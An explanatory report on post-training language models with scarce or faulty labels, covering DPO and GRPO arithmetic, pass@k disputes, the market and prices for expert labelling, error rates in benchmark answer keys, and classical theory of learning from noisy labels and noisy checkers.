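# Training AI models when correct answers are scarce, wrong or missing

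## How models learn from labels, and what it means for correct answers to be missing

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and writes by drawing from those probabilities. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing text. In a later phase, called post-training, they adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions and solve problems, which requires some indication of which responses are good. Labels provide that indication. A label is the answer, score or ranking attached to a training example, such as the worked solution to a geometry problem or a note that one translation reads better than another. An answer key is the set of answers used to mark a model's responses in training or testing.

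Labels for school arithmetic are easy to get. Harder tasks need expert labels, which only people with specialist training can give reliably. These labels are expensive and often wrong, and sometimes nobody can supply them. Developers most want models to improve on these hard tasks, so researchers have tried to train models without a full set of correct answers. Some of these attempts appear to work, but it is not obvious what a model could learn the correct answer from if nobody supplied it.

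### Three ways a label enters training

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides post-training into imitation of given answers, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning against an automatic check. Developers often run all three in turn on a single model, as they did for *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented family of models. Each stage starts from a base model, which here means the model as it stood before that stage.

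Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, is the simplest way to use a label. The developer supplies a question with a complete answer, and training raises the probability of each successive piece of that answer. Somebody has to write out the whole answer, and training raises the probability of a wrong answer just as it does a correct one.

Preference training asks less of the labeller. People often find it easier to judge which of two responses is better than to write an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. The label is then a preference pair: two responses to one question, with one marked as better. Earlier methods used such pairs to train a separate reward model, which scores responses, and then trained the language model to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate model and trains on the pairs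 directly, by minimising this quantity, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

Here x is the question, y⁺ the better response and y⁻ the worse one. π(y⁺|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the better response, and π₀(y⁺|x) is the probability given to the same response by a frozen reference copy, usually the model at the start of this stage. Their ratio measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of that response. β sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference copy. When β is large, a small shift in the ratios is enough to lower the loss. σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

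At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better response and halves that of the worse one, the bracket becomes 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693), about 0.139, and the loss falls to about 0.626. The more wrongly the current model ranks a pair, the more weight the update gives that pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

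The formula uses only the difference between the two ratios, so the loss can fall even when the better response becomes less likely, provided that the worse one's ratio falls more. The formula also doesn't require the better response to be right, so researchers can try DPO on pairs in which both responses are wrong.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no written solution and no ranking. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under that name. The model samples responses to a question, a checker marks each one, and training makes accepted responses more likely. A checker is any procedure that marks a response right or wrong, such as comparing the final answer with an answer key, running a program against a test suite, or passing a formal proof to a proof assistant (software that verifies each step). It may also be another model acting as judge. Zhu and Kang (2026) observe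 in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that when the checker uses an answer key, an accurate reward depends on both a correct key and a reliable comparison, and that either can fail without the other.

### One question, eight responses

The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect on each question. GRPO does not need this second model because it samples several responses to the same question and uses their average reward as the estimate. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model. RLVR usually replaces the reward model with a checker that passes or fails each response, and it often uses fewer responses per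 question. The Olmo 3 training runs in *WildTrace* (2026) used eight.

If the checker accepts two responses in a group of eight, giving those two a reward of 1 and the rest 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO scores each response by subtracting the mean from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. An accepted response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the two accepted responses and lowers that of the other six, with limits on how far each update can move the model.

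An accepted response scores higher when fewer responses are accepted. If the checker had accepted only one of the eight, that response would have scored about +2.65. The score depends only on the checker's verdicts, so a wrong response that the checker accepted would get the same +2.65 as a right one.

If the checker accepts all eight responses, or rejects all eight, every reward equals the mean, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This matters when answers are scarce, because developers most want a signal on the questions that the model never gets right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats the case in which every response is wrong as the central weakness of ordinary RLVR, because without a correct sample there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. Many experiments leave such questions out from the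 start. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) kept only questions that the model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. Results from such experiments concern questions that the model could already solve some of the time.

### Why one success rate can rise while another falls

Researchers measure these models with pass@1 and pass@k. Pass@1 is the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single attempt, averaged over attempts. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and estimate this chance as 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example,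 two correct responses out of eight give a pass@4 of 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

When k is large, pass@k can be high even if the success rate per attempt is low, but not if it is extremely low. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, gives the probability of at least one success in 256 attempts as 0.92 when the success rate per attempt is 0.01, but only 0.025 when it is 0.0001. Suppose a test has two questions, and before training a model solves the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 1%. Its pass@1 is 25.5% and its pass@256 is about 96%. If training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.01%, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to about 51%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this pattern in real models as a polarisation of success rates.

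The pattern became disputed after Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR models with their base models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The RLVR models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, since hand inspection found sound reasoning behind a correct answer on 24 of 25 very hard school-level problems that the base model had solved at least once. Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed one model during training and found the same split. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% while pass@256 fell from 75.2%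 to 70.6%.

It is less clear how general the reversal is. Yang re-examined nine public RLVR models at the usual limits on response length and found a statistically supported crossing in only one, narrowly, and in none after correcting for multiple tests. Length limits distort the comparison because base models write longer responses and hit the limit more often, and unfinished responses count as wrong. With a generous limit and 1,060 fresh competition problems, there was a crossing for two small models and no statistically supported loss for two larger ones. Where the loss was real, it came from the 2% to 3% of questions on which training had made the model repeat one wrong answer. Results on most hard questions improved. A fall in pass@k is therefore possible but a poor default assumption, and a rise in pass@1 alone does not show how many questions the model can now solve.

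### Four situations that go by one name

"No correct answers available" covers at least four different predicaments, and a remedy for one may be useless for another.

Often the answer is known, or a competent person could work it out, but getting it is expensive. More money buys more labels of this sort. One example is translating a plain-language question into a database query. To obtain reliable queries for 600 such questions, Zhu and Kang had one author propose a correction and a second verify it. The two repeated this until the query passed, and another author settled disagreements.

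On other tasks, competent people disagree. A request for a shop's "best customers" could mean those who spend most or those who order most often, and two good analysts may write different queries without either making a mistake. Zhu and Kang list the ambiguity of natural language as one reason such datasets contain so many faulty labels. A third analyst may produce a majority, but the label then records a choice between readings, and a model whose query follows the other reading gets no reward.

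Nobody knows the answers to some questions, such as whether an unproved mathematical conjecture is true. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists theorem proving and reasoning in languages with little written material as tasks where correct answers are unavailable. The language tasks are probably a different case, since speakers could answer many of the questions if someone found and paid them. People can sometimes compare two answers without knowing the correct one. In one of the paper's examples, the shortest route through a network has length 5, and a model proposes routes of length 8 and 11. Anyone can add up the lengths of the two proposed routes and prefer the shorter one without knowing the shortest possible route.

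In the last predicament, the checker covers only part of what matters, which is easy to miss because labels exist and look complete. Zhu and Kang cite thin test coverage in SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, where a program can pass the supplied tests and still be faulty. Checking only final answers leaves the same gap in mathematics. Rahman and colleagues found models that reached correct answers through steps that did not support them, and the checker rewarded those responses in full. Such a checker would pass bad reasoning even if it never misjudged a final answer. This differs from the problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, where Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) consider checkers that reject correct answers or accept incorrect ones, and treat these as two separate error rates.

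### Where the missing information comes from

When a model improves without being given the correct answers, the information it learns from still comes from somewhere. The three main possible sources are what the model has already learned, another model, and a check against something outside both models.

A model that solves a question in 14 of 128 attempts can already produce the right answer, but not reliably. Sharpening is training that concentrates probability on answers the model already favoured, and it can raise pass@1 without adding any new solution. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR does little beyond sharpening, since the base models could already produce the reasoning in the trained models' responses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise treats ordinary RLVR as a reweighting of what the base model contains. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses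 a mathematical model in which questions share solution strategies, and shows that once those strategies specialise, every update that raises pass@1 lowers success on some question.

Yuan and colleagues disagree with the stronger conclusion. They tracked questions that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and found that a fair number became solvable during training. A larger number of previously solvable questions became unsolvable, which hid the gain in the total. Their evidence weakens the argument that a falling pass@256 means the model learned nothing new. It does not quite establish that the model did learn something new, because a model that answers a question correctly one time in a thousand will still fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. The base model may already have been able to solve some of the newly solvable questions on rare occasions, and training made those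 successes common.

Another model is a more straightforward source. Yue and colleagues found that, unlike RLVR, training on a stronger model's responses could extend the range of problems a model solves. This source is easy to overlook when the other model only ranks or filters answers. Yao and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of wrong answers. In their main experiments, the much stronger GPT-4o judged which answer in each pair was less wrong, and its judgements may account for part of the gain.

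An outside check gets its information from running a program or verifying a proof. Its yes-or-no result carries at most one bit per response, far less than a written solution, but it can be correct even when no person or model has already answered the question. Comparing a response with an answer key is also external to the model, but someone has to supply the answer.

A single experiment can draw on all three sources, and some kinds of evidence separate them better than others. Audits of datasets measure what expert labels cost and how often they are wrong. Mathematical theory shows how much label error training can tolerate, which in simple cases can be calculated from Youden's index, the rate at which a checker accepts right responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Experiments with weaker supervisors or easier questions test whether a model can outperform the source of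 its labels. Training on wrong answers alone tests whether a ranking among errors contains useful information. Deliberately corrupting an answer key shows how much its correctness contributed. Removing the key leaves only intrinsic rewards, which researchers compute from the model's own outputs, such as its confidence. Experiments with a handful of labels help show how much the starting model contributes, since so few examples can hold little information. Programs, proof assistants and similar checkers show how much training can gain from verdicts on responses when nobody has written down the answer.

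## What expert labels cost and how often they are wrong

Developers can pay for answers that a competent person could work out. Much of the early demand was for simple labels that almost anyone could give. Developers bought these from crowd-work platforms such as Appen, which offer volume but lack expertise, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. By April 2026 demand was growing fast for legal review, medical reasoning, doctorate-level science problems and checks on advanced code, according to ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] AI가 일자리 뺏는다더니…의사·변호사 몸값 더 뛰었다, 왜?*.

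Developers have to buy this material because most professions leave little public record of how people do the work. Programmers have published huge amounts of code and discussions of what went wrong, and anyone can run a program to see whether it works. A petroleum engineer who combines well data, old files and specialist software to decide on a next step leaves no such record. Textbooks cover the subject, but not the series of decisions the engineer makes on the job. The example comes from 虎嗅网's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), an article about Handshake, a student recruitment company that now sells training data.

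### What the experts produce

Experts write complete answers for models to imitate, and they rank responses for preference training. Contrary Research describes physicians comparing several chains of diagnostic reasoning and marking the best one. Experts also look for tasks a model can't yet do. Mercor, one of the largest companies connecting experts with AI developers, has them write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematics problems hard enough to make a model fail. The experts then correct the model's answer, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*.

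A legal memo or a treatment plan can be partly right, so experts also write rubrics, which break one judgement into separate criteria. The first version of APEX, Mercor's test of professional work, had 200 cases, each of which would take a professional one to eight hours. About 100 experts helped develop it. The rubrics averaged 29 criteria per case, or about 5,800 in total, and an expert could get any of them wrong.

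The newest product is the task environment, a simulated workplace in which a model can act. For example, a model might have to build a table of revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program, and an automatic grader would compare the result with a reference solution. Barber and Denain gathered prices from 18 people in this business for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, but an especially complex software task can occasionally reach $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a faithful replica of a product like Slack at around $300,000. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much.

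Those prices are low compared with the cost of training on the tasks. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during reinforcement learning. A developer that saves a few hundred dollars on a badly made task can therefore waste several times that amount training on it.

### What an hour of expertise costs

In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). That is well above the usual rate. Mercor's own pages listed $60 to $150 an hour for lawyers, $60 to $180 for finance specialists and $110 to $250 for doctors in the second half of 2026, according to Dagens PS. Mercor gave its average as $111, while its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said about $125. Contrary Research had reported an average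 of $85 in October 2025. Pay may have risen by about 30% in a year, but a shift towards better-paid professions would also raise the average.

AI trainers across the industry earn an average of $31 an hour, and simple tasks pay $12 to $25, according to figures Mercor compiled from job sites. Credentials don't fully explain the differences in pay. Earlier listings in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* offered poets up to $150 an hour and video editors up to $45. Workers can also receive less than the advertised rate. Dagens PS cites a report by the broadcaster Yle about a company that promised at least €26 an hour for labelling in Swedish, while workers described pay as low as €3.

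Developers pay more than the expert's wage because the intermediary takes a share. Mercor pays its contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. At that ratio, an hour for which the expert earns $111 costs the developer about $167. If one expert spends an hour writing an answer and another spends an hour checking it, the label costs about $333, and 10,000 labels cost $3.3 million. A task price of $200 to $2,000 would buy roughly one to twelve hours at the same rate.

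### How much money is in the market

The sellers usually publicise gross revenue, which includes the money they pay contractors, and they tend to annualise it by multiplying a recent month by twelve. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports Foody's claim of $3 billion in November 2026, which is twelve times the $250 million in gross sales he gave for the latest month. The smaller company micro1 grew from $100 million to $500 million in eight months on the same measure, according to Inc. Russia, which was relaying TechCrunch. Inc. Russia also says that micro1 keeps 60% to 70% of this money, but it puts net revenue at $150 million to $200 million, which is only 30% to 40% of $500 million. The two statements are consistent only if 60% to 70% is the share that micro1 pays out, as it is at Handshake.

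| Seller | Gross revenue | Period | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026 | A financial document seen by The Information, in 茄子 |
| Mercor | $3 billion, annualised | November 2026 | Its chief executive, in NDTV |
| Handshake, AI training only | About $1 billion a year | August 2026 | Its chief executive, in 虎嗅网 |
| micro1 | $500 million, annualised | 2026 | A source of TechCrunch's, in Inc. Russia |
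| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | 2024 | Contrary Research |
| Scale AI | About $870 million | 2024 | Contrary Research |

Adding these figures up would not give the size of the market, because they cover different periods and include some revenue from customers other than model developers. Model developers supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026.

Spending by individual developers is harder to find out. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The investment firm Wing VC, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, estimated Anthropic's actual spending under contracts signed in 2025 at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected it to grow three to five times into 2026. Even the top of that range is well below $1 billion, so the larger figure is best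 read as a plan. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes an internal forecast that put OpenAI's training data at $500 million for one year and projected that the cost would fall later. The forecast doesn't establish what OpenAI pays in late 2026.

Computing costs far more than any of this. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, $1 billion a year on environments would be about 2.5% of its annual computing and infrastructure bill. A developer with that budget could afford many more expert labels if it could get good ones.

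The sellers disagree about what makes expert labels hard to supply. Foody says demand for experts is three to four times what Mercor can supply, though he has an interest in describing his product as scarce. A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed said that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that the difficulty was managing them and checking their work. A researcher at a newer laboratory asked how a buyer can tell that contractors aren't simply using language models. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman told Mint's reporter that the company had caught some of them using AI to critique AI. Such labels give the developer a model's output instead of the expert knowledge it paid for.

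### Whether demand falls once a model has learned the work

Once a model masters a task, developers don't need to buy it again. Barber and Denain's interviewees described this happening within a single training run. They wanted new tasks that the model solves at least 2% to 3% of the time, and they might replace a task with a harder one once the model solves it about 70% of the time. The same may be happening to whole subjects. One interviewee said that demand for mathematics tasks "might be shrinking", and a founder said that these tasks are easy to make but that training on them doesn't improve other abilities as much.

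Individual experts have this problem too. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge AI, told reporters that he writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, then gets an answer from the latest version of ChatGPT in half an hour. Video description is another example. One of Mercor's contractors told Mint that her projects included captioning everything that happened in video clips. Inc. Russia reports that micro1 now generates video descriptions without human involvement, which has helped raise its profit margins.

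Garrett Lord, Handshake's chief executive, argues that each new generation of models needs more complex tasks, so total demand keeps growing. Foody agrees, writing in PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve. Revenue so far supports them, but total spending can rise even as work in one field disappears, and none of these companies publishes revenue by subject. The evidence that particular kinds of work are disappearing is a few interviews and examples, and nobody has measured how fast it happens.

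If developers keep buying labels only for questions that models can't yet answer, those questions will get harder as models improve. Fewer people can answer harder questions, and even fewer can tell when an answer is wrong.

### How often specialists agree with a published key

Developers rarely let outsiders see the labels they buy. Published test sets are easier to examine, and specialists of the same sort write them.

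*GPQA* (Rein et al., 2023) contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by people who held doctorates or were studying for them. Other specialists in the same field matched the answer key 65% of the time. Skilled people from other fields matched it 34% of the time, after spending more than half an hour on each question with unrestricted web access. Guessing among the four options would have given 25%.

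Specialists disagreed with the answer key on 35% of questions, but some of them had made mistakes that they recognised once they saw the intended answer, so 35% is not the key's error rate. Excluding those clear mistakes raised agreement to 74%. In the other 26% of cases, the specialist may have been wrong without realising it, the question may have had more than one defensible answer, or the key may have been wrong. Even when a specialist agrees with the key, both may be wrong, because two people with the same training can share a misconception. The widely used Diamond subset keeps 198 questions that specialists did well on and most outsiders failed, which should remove many of the questions with doubtful answers.

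### Why the hardest tests collect wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, contains 2,500 questions from many academic fields. Its organisers accepted a question only if leading models of the time failed to answer it. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for science, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions by running a literature-searching program over them and having human specialists examine a sample. It concluded that published research directly contradicted the answer, or the reasoning given for it, for about 29% of the questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each of which lasted less than a thousandth of a second, and it may not be a gas.

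The exam's organisers responded with their own specialist review and estimated an error rate of about 18% for biology, chemistry and health questions, and about 15% for the whole public set. The gap between 29% and 18% may be partly due to different standards, since specialists don't always judge an answer wrong when a paper contradicts it. At either rate, a model that answered every question in these subjects correctly would have a substantial share of its answers marked wrong.

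FutureHouse partly blamed the review process, which did not require reviewers to verify an author's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. The rule that models must fail every question would raise the error rate even with better reviewers. Suppose authors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 950. The organisers discard those 760 questions and keep the other 190 with correct keys. They also keep almost all of the 50 with wrong keys, because a model seldom gives the same wrong answer as the author. The finished test has about 240 questions, and about 21% of its keys are wrong, compared with 5% of the submissions.

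The same effect can build up in any collection of problems that models fail. Professional mathematicians wrote FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. The hardest tier, which launched with 50 problems in July 2025, has 43 in the new version. The share of wrong answers may be lower than 42%, because some errors may have been in the questions. Many of the errors lasted until a few months before the best models reached the top of the scale. While models were solving only a few problems, a low score looked the same whether the mathematics was too hard or the answer key was wrong.

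### What 59.4% of the failures means

Software tests have the same problem, even though they don't rely on one written answer. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 repair tasks from real software projects and uses automated tests to check whether a model's repair works. These tasks came from a larger collection, which OpenAI hired 93 software developers in 2024 to screen for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers reviewed each task.

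In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 jobs and found that at least 59.4% of the audited jobs had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate across all 500 is bound to be lower, because OpenAI had picked jobs that models often failed, and even good models fail when the tests reject correct solutions.

The audit found faults in 59.4% of 138 jobs, or 82 jobs, so at least 16.4% of the full set of 500 are faulty. The true figure is higher if any of the other 362 jobs have faults. The audit had little chance of catching the thin tests that Zhu and Kang described, because OpenAI looked at jobs that models failed, and models would tend to pass jobs with thin tests.

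OpenAI later examined SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor from Scale AI, and judged about 30% of its 731 tasks to be faulty. That is a share of the whole set, so it is comparable to the older benchmark's 16.4% minimum, not to the 59.4%. SWE-bench Pro may therefore have a higher proportion of faulty tasks than the older benchmark.

### When the experts disagree with one another

All these audits assume that a correct answer exists for the key to match. That assumption is weaker for open-ended work, which makes up much of what developers now buy from doctors and lawyers. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) tests models on 5,000 health conversations, using rubrics that 262 physicians wrote. In one part of the project, several physicians judged whether the same response met a given criterion, such as sending someone to emergency care when necessary. Pairs of physicians agreed about 55% to 75% of the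 time, depending on the kind of criterion.

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because people who mark at random also agree fairly often. If two physicians each passed 70% of responses without reading them, they would agree 58% of the time, both passing 49% of responses and both failing 9%. At the bottom of the range, one physician's mark may be little help in predicting what a colleague would decide.

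When two physicians disagree on a label, a developer can pay a third to break the tie. This corrects the label if one of the first two overlooked a symptom. But if the first two disagree about how much caution a worried patient needs, the majority vote only shows which view was more common among the physicians hired.

### From test sets to training sets

All of these error rates come from tests, because developers seldom publish their training sets. One exception is the BIRD collection of database queries, in which Zhu and Kang found many faulty labels. There is reason to expect private training data to contain more errors than published tests. The makers of a test set can check each question several times because the set is small, and rivals have a strong incentive to find any mistakes that remain. A training set may have many thousands of tasks, which contractors write quickly.

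Training sets also go through a filter that tests like Humanity's Last Exam lack. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts before they would use a task. One founder was wary of tasks the model never solved, since they might be impossible, unless a second person had solved them without seeing the answer. Requiring a success removes many of the wrong answer keys that would remain in a test built from questions models fail. A wrong key still gets through if the model sometimes makes the same mistake as the expert, which is most likely when the mistake is common or the expert copied the answer from a model. The remaining errors would then be systematic, recurring on the same kind of question, and training on them would reward the model for mistakes it was already prone to make.

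The price of expert labels and their error rate don't show how much a model would improve with more labels or more accurate ones. Mercor's revenue reflects what developers think expert labels are worth, and they may be overpaying. An error rate of 20% in a training set might ruin a model or hardly affect it, depending on how the errors are distributed and how the training uses the labels. To find out, someone has to train the same model on the faulty labels and on corrected ones and compare the results.

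## What theory says about learning from faulty labels

The harm from faulty labels depends on how many there are and which questions they affect. Random errors occur independently of the question, as when a careful labeller occasionally clicks the wrong box. Systematic errors recur on the same kind of question, as when a group of doctors all learned the same outdated rule. With enough data, a learner can average out random errors, but more data with the same systematic errors only makes the mistake look better supported. Theorists have worked out exact results for simple learners, and some of the reasoning carries over to language models.

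### How much extra data random errors cost

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied a learner that must pick one rule from a finite list, using examples with yes-or-no labels. In their example, a customs official learns to recognise smugglers by sight. The official searches each traveller to check, but each search independently gives the wrong verdict with probability η. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits Angluin and Laird with the first treatment of such errors in learning theory.

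If every verdict were right, the official could discard any rule that contradicted a single one. With random errors this would soon eliminate the correct rule too, so Angluin and Laird instead choose the rule that contradicts the fewest labels. Suppose a rule misjudges a fraction d of travellers. It contradicts a label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong:

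contradiction rate = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

For the correct rule d is 0, so its rate is η, and every other rule has a higher rate as long as η is below one half. For example, with perfect labels, a rule that misjudges 10% of travellers contradicts 10% of the labels and the correct rule contradicts none. At η = 0.3 the two rates are 34% and 30%, and at η = 0.45 they are 46% and 45%. The correct rule still has the lower rate, but the official needs many more examples to detect the smaller difference.

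The number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the data requirement grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². It is 6.25 times as large at η = 0.3 and 100 times as large at η = 0.45. At η = 0.5, the labels are random and no amount of data helps, as the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains. The official doesn't have to know η in advance, because the lowest contradiction rate among the candidate rules estimates it. Computation can be a bigger obstacle, since finding the rule with the fewest contradictions is infeasible in general, even for some very simple kinds of rule.

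### Why the average error rate can mislead

The tolerance for label error rates approaching 50% depends on the errors being independent. Angluin and Laird contrast it with a proof by Kearns and Li that, for most kinds of rule, no method can guarantee success if an adversary controls a share of the examples as large as the error the learner will accept. Given enough data, someone who wants a 95% accurate rule could therefore cope with 45% random errors, but not with 5% chosen to do the most damage.

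Label errors can mislead a learner even when no adversary chooses them. In another of Angluin and Laird's examples, there are only two kinds of item, and the correct label for both is yes. Item A makes up 10% of the data and gets the wrong label 60% of the time. Item B makes up the other 90% and gets the wrong label 48% of the time. The correct rule therefore contradicts 49.2% of all labels, which is below one half, but the rule "no to A, yes to B" contradicts only 47.2%. More data would make the learner more confident in the wrong rule. The labels need to be right more often than wrong on each kind of item that the learner can tell apart, not just on average.

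### Asking several labellers

A developer can also try to remove errors before training, by putting the same question to several people and keeping the majority answer. Suppose five people answer a two-way question, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three are right is

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.84

If eleven people each label correctly 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority label will be right 92% of the time. But if five people with the same accuracy always make the same mistakes, their majority label will be right only 70% of the time, so the developer pays for five labels and gets the accuracy of one.

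Most groups probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a shared misconception makes all five labellers wrong on 20% of questions, and each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each person is right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 79% of the time, and hiring more people can't raise that above 80%. Voting can even reduce accuracy. Five independent labellers who are each right 40% of the time give a correct majority only 32% of the time.

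A developer who knows which labellers are reliable can give their votes more weight. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating reliability without an answer key. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each labeller's error rates by comparing their labels with those answers. It then recomputes the answers, giving more weight to the reliable labellers, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

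The method estimates each labeller's accuracy from how often the labellers agree. Suppose labellers A and B agree on 74% of two-way questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If their mistakes are independent and equally common for both answers, these figures fit accuracies of 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C, but they also fit 10%, 20% and 30%. The labels can't rule out the second set, so the developer has to assume that labellers are usually right. The developer also has to assume independence, because two people with the same misconception agree often, so they look more reliable than they are.

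Weighting may not help much in practice. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) cites evidence that most elaborate methods for combining labels from crude automatic rules did not significantly outperform a plain majority vote once a model had trained on the combined labels.

### How a noisy checker changes a model

In reinforcement learning, Youden's index, J, is the rate at which the checker accepts right responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. A perfect checker has J = 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has J = 0. If J is negative, the checker accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than right ones. When a two-way label flips with probability η, J is (1 − η) − η, or 1 − 2η, the same quantity that sets the data requirement in Angluin and Laird's result.

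Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used J to calculate how GRPO changes a model's responses to a single question. Let p now be the share of the model's responses that are wrong. Let a be the rate at which the checker accepts right responses and b the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, so J = a − b. The average reward is

q = a(1 − p) + bp = a − Jp

Every reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)), and the average GRPO scores are

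right response: (a − q)/σ = Jp/σ

wrong response: (b − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ

To see how these scores change the model, let a single number z represent its tendency to answer wrongly, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each response moves z by its score multiplied by the slope of its log-probability. That slope is 1 − p for a wrong response and −p for a right one. Averaging over both kinds gives

p × [−J(1 − p)/σ] × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × [Jp/σ] × (−p) = −(J/σ) p(1 − p)

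A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying by that factor, and by the learning rate, gives the rate at which the share of wrong responses changes during training:

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and no longer an error rate. Every factor except J is positive as long as the model gives some right and some wrong responses, so whether the share of wrong responses rises or falls depends only on the sign of J. The share falls towards zero if J is positive, stays the same on average if J is zero, and rises towards one if J is negative.

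Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate". In their equation, training with a noisy checker reaches the same final accuracy as training with a perfect one, but takes longer. A developer could then make up for a poor checker by using more computation.

For example, a checker that accepts 80% of right responses and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.5. Suppose the model gets 75% of its answers wrong. The average reward is then 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.425, with a standard deviation of about 0.494. After normalization, a right response scores +0.76 on average and a wrong one −0.25, a gap of about 1.01. With a perfect checker, the scores would be +1.73 and −0.58, a gap of 2.31. The noisy checker therefore moves the model about 44% as fast as a perfect one.

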